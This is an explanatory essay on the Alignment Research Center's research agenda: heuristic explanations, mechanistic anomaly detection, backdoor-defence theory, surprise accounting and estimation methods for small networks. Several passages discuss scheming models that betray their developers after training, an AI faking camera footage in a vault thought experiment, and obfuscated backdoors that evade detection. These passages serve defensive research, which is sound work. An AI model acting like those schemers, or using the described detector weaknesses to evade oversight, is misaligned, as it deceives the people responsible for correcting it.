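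As a simple case, suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre. You could use the samples to estimate the centre, then calculate the model's average output over the whole curve. With $T$ samples, the expected squared error shrinks as $1/T$. Running the model on each sample and averaging the results gives the same rate, but the error is larger by a constant factor. The separation looks harder to maintain when the model's environment includes people and other AI systems, because they may well be trying to fool somebody. Winer says ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data.

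### The cost of explaining too much

Even if everyone agreed on which facts need explaining, a limited search might still focus on the wrong ones. Matolcsi called the problem of directing this limited effort "capacity allocation". In 2025, ARC planned to score explanations by how much they explained and how important that was, and to have an optimiser build them piece by piece.

Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts without connecting them. An explanation of its behaviour must mention both, and by most standards it would be better if it derived both from gravity. A search that scores explanations higher for depth might therefore look for Newton's theory, which the model never learned. This could take any amount of compute, because the compute used to train the model doesn't limit how much is needed for discoveries the model didn't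 make. The search could run out of compute before it found anything about deception.

Restricting the search to the model's own thinking would not help much. People know many things about themselves that they cannot explain, and Matolcsi expected the same of AI systems. He thought ARC would have to reward only explanations that the model itself knows, but he doubted that "what the model knows" is precise enough to put into a score. For a tiny network that does one arithmetic task, the phrase seemed meaningless to him.

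ARC also considered working backwards from catastrophe. A weaker, trusted model might reliably recognise dangerous actions if it could run for a very long time. Researchers could then ask why it almost never flags the stronger model's actions as dangerous, and trace the answer back to the relevant parts of the stronger model. Matolcsi knew of no way to do this tracing. For example, a good chess network and an exhaustive search of all possible games will often choose the same move, but he could not imagine matching the network's internal activity to steps in the search.

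One defender of the plan answered that ordinary training already solves a problem that looks just as hopeless. A network does not have room to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, so it has to compress some facts into general rules while storing others, like "Obama", directly. Developers don't choose which facts go where; that gets settled as they train the network to reduce the loss. If the search for explanations ran closely enough in parallel with training, it would treat as basic the same facts that the network does. Deliberately deceiving people requires some reasoning, so deception would not be one of those facts.

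Matolcsi was not persuaded that the search for explanations would reliably uncover scheming. He could accept that training favours simple models that fit the data, and that this leads models to learn a useful picture of the world, but a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out scheming. The search would have to uncover scheming even when doing so neither helps explain the model's performance nor makes the explanation simpler, while ignoring countless other details that are equally irrelevant to performance. The analogy with training gives no reason to expect this, because nothing in training distinguishes schemes from those other details.

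The 2026 reply drops the attempt to choose what to explain. Christiano now imagines a family of estimators

$$G_m(X \mid \pi),$$

where $X$ is the quantity to estimate, $\pi$ is the explanation, and $m$ is the amount of compute available. For a network with a trillion parameters, $\pi$ would also have roughly a trillion parameters, and would record all the structure that training put into the network. The same $\pi$ should help with any typical question about it. A very specific question that takes $n$ bits to write down might need another $n$ bits of advice. The endless unstructured details of the network's behaviour stay out of $\pi$, and the estimator captures more of them as $m$ grows.

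If this works, ARC does not need to know in advance that deception matters, because the explanation will include its mechanism along with everything else. But ARC must now explain all the learned structure in the network, and Christiano acknowledges that this makes the plan look much more ambitious. He also leaves one allocation problem, deciding which facts about the world to model. He proposes learning every fact needed to predict the model's loss, which should include at least everything the model could have learned by reducing that loss. Matolcsi thanked Christiano for posting this but said that he himself was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it.

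The plan also has a practical weakness that the new estimators do not fix. The search has to run alongside training from the start, including the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Matolcsi thought that if ARC finished its method and took it to a company still building on a model from 2024, ARC might have to ask the company to start over.

Following the model's training from the start helps answer the reader of *Returning to ARC* who called the plan a bet on P = NP. Recovering two large prime numbers from their product may be extremely hard, but anyone who watched them being multiplied already knows them.

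ARC's conjecture could therefore be true even if P and NP are different. It could also be false, because training might produce, with little computation, a behaviour whose explanation is hard to find even for someone who watched every step. Even P = NP would not guarantee the conjecture. The methods it would provide could still take far longer than a constant multiple of the training time, which is ARC's target, and a short explanation may not exist.

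### Competent agents and their tools

We explain much of the world through what people want. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop in the morning because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job, even though he doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. He called this a teleological explanation, meaning one that relies on an agent's goal. He thought that in a world full of agents, no explanation could be reasonably short without some such steps.

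For the diamond in the vault, such an explanation might be that the cameras show a diamond because a very competent AI wants them to. This is equally true whether the AI guards the diamond or hacks the cameras, so the explanation can't distinguish the two cases, as the plan required. The same problem can arise if the AI hires people or builds another AI, and the explanation relies on them to achieve the goal somehow. ARC's usual answer was that an explanation only has to contain as much knowledge as the model does, but Matolcsi never understood how to make that precise.

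Christiano agrees that if your AI builds another one, both you and your AI will be uncertain whether the new system is aligned. ARC hopes to give automated researchers the same alignment techniques that it gives human ones, but does not promise that every later system will be safe. This reply narrows what ARC claims for the plan, but leaves open how much an explanation of the original AI may assume about the agents around it.

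Ordinary tools raise a similar question, because when a model succeeds by running code or searching the web, part of the reason lies outside its weights. Christiano would train a component on data to predict facts such as "the calculator gives accurate results". He expects that if ARC fails, it will probably fail to explain networks even in well-defined settings such as a code interpreter.

### When is a reason unusual?

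Even if ARC had a good explanation, it would still have to work out how to use it. Mechanistic anomaly detection depends on separating normal reasons from new ones, and Matolcsi doubted that it would draw the line in the right place. In one hypothetical case, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to seize a diamond, and the AI in charge of the vault builds its own swarm, which shoots them down so that the diamond drops back into place. The diamond is still in the vault, but perhaps not for the usual reason, since nothing like this happened in the trusted data. A detector strict enough to catch camera tampering might well flag this too. Matolcsi feared that even a slightly unfamiliar drill would set off the detector, whereas his colleagues expected false alarms only in stranger cases.

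ARC's proposed remedy relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI protects the diamond honestly and you remove half of its actions, the robber may steal the diamond, but every camera will show that it is gone. If the AI is faking the footage and you remove half of its actions, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty case. So ARC could use the predictor to see what would happen under many partial versions of a plan, and reject the plan if any of them produced contradictory footage.

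Matolcsi thought this was clever but saw several ways it could fail. There are exponentially many partial versions to check, although he expected a good search could handle that. If the AI hires people to do the tampering, removing some of its actions may leave the footage consistent. If the *robber* is tampering with the cameras while the AI defends them, removing half of the AI's actions leaves half of the cameras undefended, so the test would wrongly flag an honest plan as tampering. ARC acknowledged this last weakness and had no solution.

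Matolcsi also doubted that the detector would catch a sudden betrayal. A scheming model behaves well in training because that is the best way to gain power later, and it turns on its developers once betrayal becomes the best way. Described like this, both actions have the same reason, so there is no anomaly to detect. A narrower description of the reasons would separate them but make false alarms more likely. He did not see why there had to be a description that avoided both missed betrayals and false alarms, and he thought the question was hard even to argue about while nobody knew what the algorithm would look like.

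On that last point, ARC's researchers now largely agree with him. Winer reports that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture. He writes that he cannot begin to articulate how it would work, and he doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic about it, but he lists it as optional in his outline of the agenda. So nobody has yet answered the nanobot example or shown that it is fatal.

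ARC's newer plan, to train a model against a prediction of how it will generalise, avoids some of this trouble. A reader asked Christiano why a model that games its training would not learn to game the explanation too. He answered that the new score would depend on how the model thinks as well as on what it does in training. He added that he would still test any such score by imagining a schemer that wants to do well on it. The test is sound, but it assumes that ARC can find explanations a schemer can't distort.

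### Is alignment in the computation at all?

Another reader of *Returning to ARC* objected that even a complete explanation of a model might not contain what we want to know. The reader saw alignment as a relation between a model, the people it serves, what they meant, and what happens as a result. Following an instruction to the letter can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, and the difference may depend on facts that appear in neither the instruction nor the model. A complete mechanism can also be summarised in endless ways, and the weights don't determine which summary captures "serving people well", so somebody has to supply that standard from outside. The reader accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system concealed information or took an irreversible step without permission.

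Christiano came closest to answering this in a reply to someone else. He divides the work by how easy it is to define the thing being explained. ARC is currently working on computational phenomena, which have exact definitions. Things that people can observe would come next, and these are still fairly easy to define. The "philosophically tangled part" is identifying something hidden, such as the diamond itself, as whatever causes a certain pattern in our observations. He has ideas about why this should work, but calls them far from a complete story.

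This could eventually help determine what a diamond is, but not whether somebody wanted it protected. For that, Winer thinks an AI should help its user stay safe and learn about the world, and leave harder questions to the user's future self. The AI must then improve the world, as that future self would judge it, without manipulating the user into approving. Winer regards this as a technical problem that ARC's tools would have to address. He suspects the tools could train a model to do it if they work at all, but he calls it the most neglected part of the agenda and says ARC will not be able to test such techniques for years.

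## What mathematics and small networks show so far

### Do short explanations exist?

The no-coincidence principle is hard to argue about without definitions of "surprising" and "explanation". Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) defines both words exactly for reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit turns different inputs into different outputs, so you can also run the circuit backwards.

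Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits. It has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have about a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving such an output, so the chance that none of them does is about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

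For $n=10$, this probability is less than 1 in $10^{444}$. Some circuits do have property $P$, but for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a program $V$ which takes a circuit $C$ and a string of advice $\pi$, runs in polynomial time (bounded by a fixed power of the input's length), and meets two conditions:

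- For every $C$ with property $P$, there is some $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ that makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such $\pi$ exists.

The advice serves as the explanation, but it can be much weaker than a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. The same calculation now gives it a chance of about $1/e$, or 37%, of having property $P$. $V$ must accept every circuit of this kind that has $P$, so it will probably also have to accept many that don't, on advice that only points out the untouched bits. If the 99% were 100%, $V$ could never accept a circuit without $P$, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC doesn't believe NP = coNP, which is the claim that whenever a problem with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

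Neyman says that many theoretical computer scientists think ARC's weaker conjecture is false too. ARC's researchers have looked at small circuits with property $P$ and found the reason obvious from the circuit, but larger circuits might be different. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025) proves that, with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Anyone who disbelieves those versions must reject either the conjecture or the assumption. The conjecture's wording may also need to change. An earlier version, about circuits that always output 1, failed because $V$ could ignore the advice and try a few random inputs. If the conjecture is false for a deeper reason, ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction.

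The conjecture is only about whether explanations exist. It could be true even if finding $\pi$ took longer than trying every possible input, so it is relevant to Christiano's first bet but doesn't support the second, riskier one.

### Can structure be hidden?

An explanation could exist but be too hard to find if someone scrambled the network's weights with a cryptographic method called indistinguishability obfuscation. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this threat through a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a function $f$ and a distribution of inputs. An input $x^*$, called the trigger, is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker builds a second function $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives a complete description of either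 $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which. This resembles mechanistic anomaly detection because the defender must judge whether a particular output was produced abnormally.

A defender with unlimited computing time can win with a probability of at most

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the attacker's chosen class can label in every possible way. So the defender nearly always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. The winning strategy is to learn the function again from small random samples, which will probably miss the altered inputs, and to let many relearned versions vote on the right answer.

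That strategy takes exponential time in general. A fast defender can protect any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. Christiano and colleagues also constructed an artificial class that a fast defender can protect but no fast algorithm can learn. The construction relies on an idealised source of randomness.

The defender does much worse when the function can be any circuit of polynomial size. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defender can then do noticeably better than guessing. In the proof, the attacker's circuit uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input. The attacker then removes from the key only the information needed to compute the trigger's bit, hard-codes the opposite bit, and obfuscates the whole circuit. The defender can see the bit the circuit outputs but can't work out what it should have been. Neural networks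 can implement circuits like this, so no efficient method can separate normal from abnormal mechanisms in every possible set of finished weights.

A defender with the original key could compute the right bit and catch the attacker. ARC hopes to get a similar advantage by following a network's structure as training adds it. Christiano and colleagues thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce their exact construction, but found it much more plausible that a trained model would be obscure in a looser sense.

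For simpler functions, looking at the mechanism can take little computation. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input's bits until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them reach a given leaf $k$ questions deep. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $k$ in the original tree and depth $k^*$ in the altered one. The trees disagree on all inputs that reach both leaves, which make up at least a fraction $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of all inputs. This fraction can't exceed $\varepsilon$, so at least one of the leaves must be deep. A random input rarely reaches a deep leaf in a tree of moderate size, so the defender can run the tree once and flag the input if its leaf is too deep.

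The obvious extension to logical formulas fails. It checks whether the pattern of inputs at each gate would be unusual for a random input, but Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor in which every gate receives every possible pattern at least one time in eight. The anomaly shows up only after you rewrite the formula in an equivalent form.

All these results assume that the trigger is random, whereas a deceptive model's "trigger" would be any sign that training is over. Relearning such a model might also reproduce the deception, since learning produced it originally. Christiano and colleagues therefore hoped for more defences like the one for decision trees, but had few examples.

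The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hasn't yet shown that watching training solves the problem. Winer, writing for ARC, says it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of identifying and using structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". His best guess is that advice about structure should take the form of compression. AlphaZero, a game-playing network, for instance, learned without human games, so the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed describe it completely. Running that description means repeating all the training, so ARC might also need a series of longer programs that run faster.

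### From proofs to surprise

Before the Alignment Research Center (ARC) settled on its current test for explanations, it supported an attempt to use proofs. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to find the largest of $k$ numbers, a task called max-of-k, and proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from 2024, describes the trade-off they found. Checking every input gives the exact accuracy but makes a very long proof. At the other extreme, proving that the network is right at least 0% of the time takes almost no work. Between these, proofs that use more of the network's structure can be shorter for the same bound, or give a better bound for the same length.

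The bounds got looser as the proofs got shorter, because a proof must assume the worst about every interaction between parts of the network, even those that make no difference. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network that followed one of the proofs but approximated the errors that the proof bounded. Its estimate was much closer to the network's true accuracy.

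A heuristic explanation doesn't guarantee anything, so it needs a different measure of quality. ARC proposed surprise accounting, in which an event with a chance of 1 in $2^b$ carries $b$ bits of surprise. You add the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning everything in it that just happened to work out, to the surprise that remains once you have the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each combination could have gone either way, so the surprise is 256 bits. If you notice that the last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, each result carries only $\log_2(4/3)$ bits. Further patterns in the gates add to the explanation but reduce what it leaves over:

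| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that the bottom half computes the exact opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. This explanation is also a proof, though a good explanation doesn't have to be one. ARC's rule is to compare the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to look for a better explanation. A lookup table is therefore a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

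### Estimating without sampling

Surprise accounting is demanding, and ARC has since concentrated on an easier test, the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator to do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computing. The estimator receives advice about the network's structure, but that advice could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network an extra input, chosen at random after the advice is fixed. This input has too many possible values for the advice to list an answer for each.

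Winer illustrates the difference with prime factors. Each whole number up to $2^{30}$ scores $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and $-1$ if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average score. If a computer checks 100 numbers and their scores sum to 10, sampling gives an estimate of $10/100 = 0.1$, on the assumption that the other billion or so numbers resemble these.

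A mechanistic estimate starts at 0, on the assumption that both scores are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. The 100 known scores then change only their own part of the average, so the estimate becomes $10/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000001. The real average is almost zero, so this is much closer than an estimate from 100 random samples, which is typically off by about 0.1. The computer can still pick which numbers to check at random, as long as its estimate doesn't rely on the rest being similar.

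Winer notes that mathematicians have proved the first presumption, and that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. If such a presumption turned out to be wrong, ARC would expect to find a structural reason, which it could give to the estimator as advice.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did something similar for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The researchers set the weights at random and estimated each resulting network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

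Their method, called cumulant propagation, carries a statistical summary of all the inputs from layer to layer, without running any input through the network. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' average values, and second-order ones measure how the neurons vary together. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the distribution departs from one. Multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants in a simple way. The effect of the fixed function is harder to calculate, so the program approximates it with a series of polynomials and drops the small terms. Users choose the highest order to track, $K$, and for networks with $n$ neurons per layer the squared error shrinks as $1/n^K$.

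The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best version reaches a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time

$$O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \quad\text{compared with}\quad O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\ \text{for sampling}.$$

The proof covers polynomial functions rather than the usual ones, and the $n$-fold advantage requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be no larger than about $1/n^2$. In experiments on the usual functions with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on steps that barely affect that number.

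Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the network's last step to output whether a value exceeded 3, and set the computing budget at about what 5,695 samples would need. Once an event is rarer than 1 in 5,695, sampling is worse than always guessing zero. Cumulant propagation's typical error stayed below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

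They also used these estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the accuracy guarantees hold only for random weights and training makes the weights less random.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made some progress beyond MLPs, and describes fairly general methods that compete with sampling on several problems involving averages of random products. It also opened the problem of deep random networks to outsiders with a 2026 contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Contestants worked on networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and could use any method, including sampling. According to AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, entries could use about $3.4\times10^{10}$ operations per network, enough to run the network on roughly 33,000 inputs.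 The prize pool was $100,000, with results due on October 1, 2026. Even a very good winning entry would cover only random networks, which ARC regards as the starting point for trained ones.

### Networks that have learned something

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Many find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The inputs come from a known mathematical distribution, so the problem of empirical regularities does not arise for these networks.

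The version for two numbers has 10 parameters. ARC divided its possible inputs into six regions. Within each region, the difference between the network's two output scores is a linear function of the inputs. In four of the regions, checking which coefficient is larger shows that the network is always right. In the other two, the coefficients agree to about 1 part in $2^{11}$, so the network can be wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal. This gives an error rate of about $1/(2\pi\times 2^{11})$, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The whole explanation has about 40 bits of surprise, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied.

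Checking region by region soon becomes infeasible, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For lists of three numbers, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in a 32-parameter network. This method roughly matched sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the network.

The version for ten numbers has 432 parameters, including 16 neurons that carry information along the list, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that some neurons track the largest number seen so far, and that others track the largest number with one entry left out. This is useful because leaving out an entry lowers the maximum only if that entry was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC also used this principle to build a network by hand with 22 such neurons, and it reached 99% accuracy.

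The trained network doesn't follow that design closely. Most of its other neurons have many connections that ARC could not untangle, and nobody has accounted for the errors in the approximations. ARC therefore has no estimate of the 95.3% figure that competes with sampling, and would consider one a major breakthrough. This gap is serious because the method is meant to work on networks with trillions of parameters.

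In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that ARC can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. ARC had already analysed the two smallest of these models by hand, so he presumably meant a method that would find the explanations automatically.

One reader replied that a tool called ATLAS had already solved the 432-parameter network, calculating an accuracy of 0.953019 from the network's weights, exactly the figure that sampling gave. The code is private, and the reader's summary omits the comparison with sampling's computing cost that ARC's challenge requires. The exact match is also odd, because sampling has random error. The tool might have been accounting for the same samples rather than predicting the average over all inputs.

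### Detecting anomalies without explaining them

Other researchers have tried mechanistic anomaly detection without waiting for explanations. A 2026 experiment tested how far a small set of trusted examples could account for a model's output on a new input. It used influence functions, which estimate how strongly particular examples affect a model's output. The method samples small variations of the model's parameters and measures how strongly the model's behaviour on the new input is linked to its behaviour on the trusted examples. If the link is weak, the detector flags the output.

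For image models with planted backdoors, the detector averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of defence across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also improved on earlier methods for several kinds of backdoor in language models, including deliberately obfuscated models. It could also distinguish several abnormal mechanisms within one model.

The detector often separates normal from abnormal causes without a heuristic explanation of either, which is an encouraging sign that discrimination is tractable. But people planted these backdoors, and a model that learned to deceive during training might be harder to catch. The detector also flags inputs unlike the training data, whereas ARC wants a detector to ignore unusual inputs that the model handles in the normal way.
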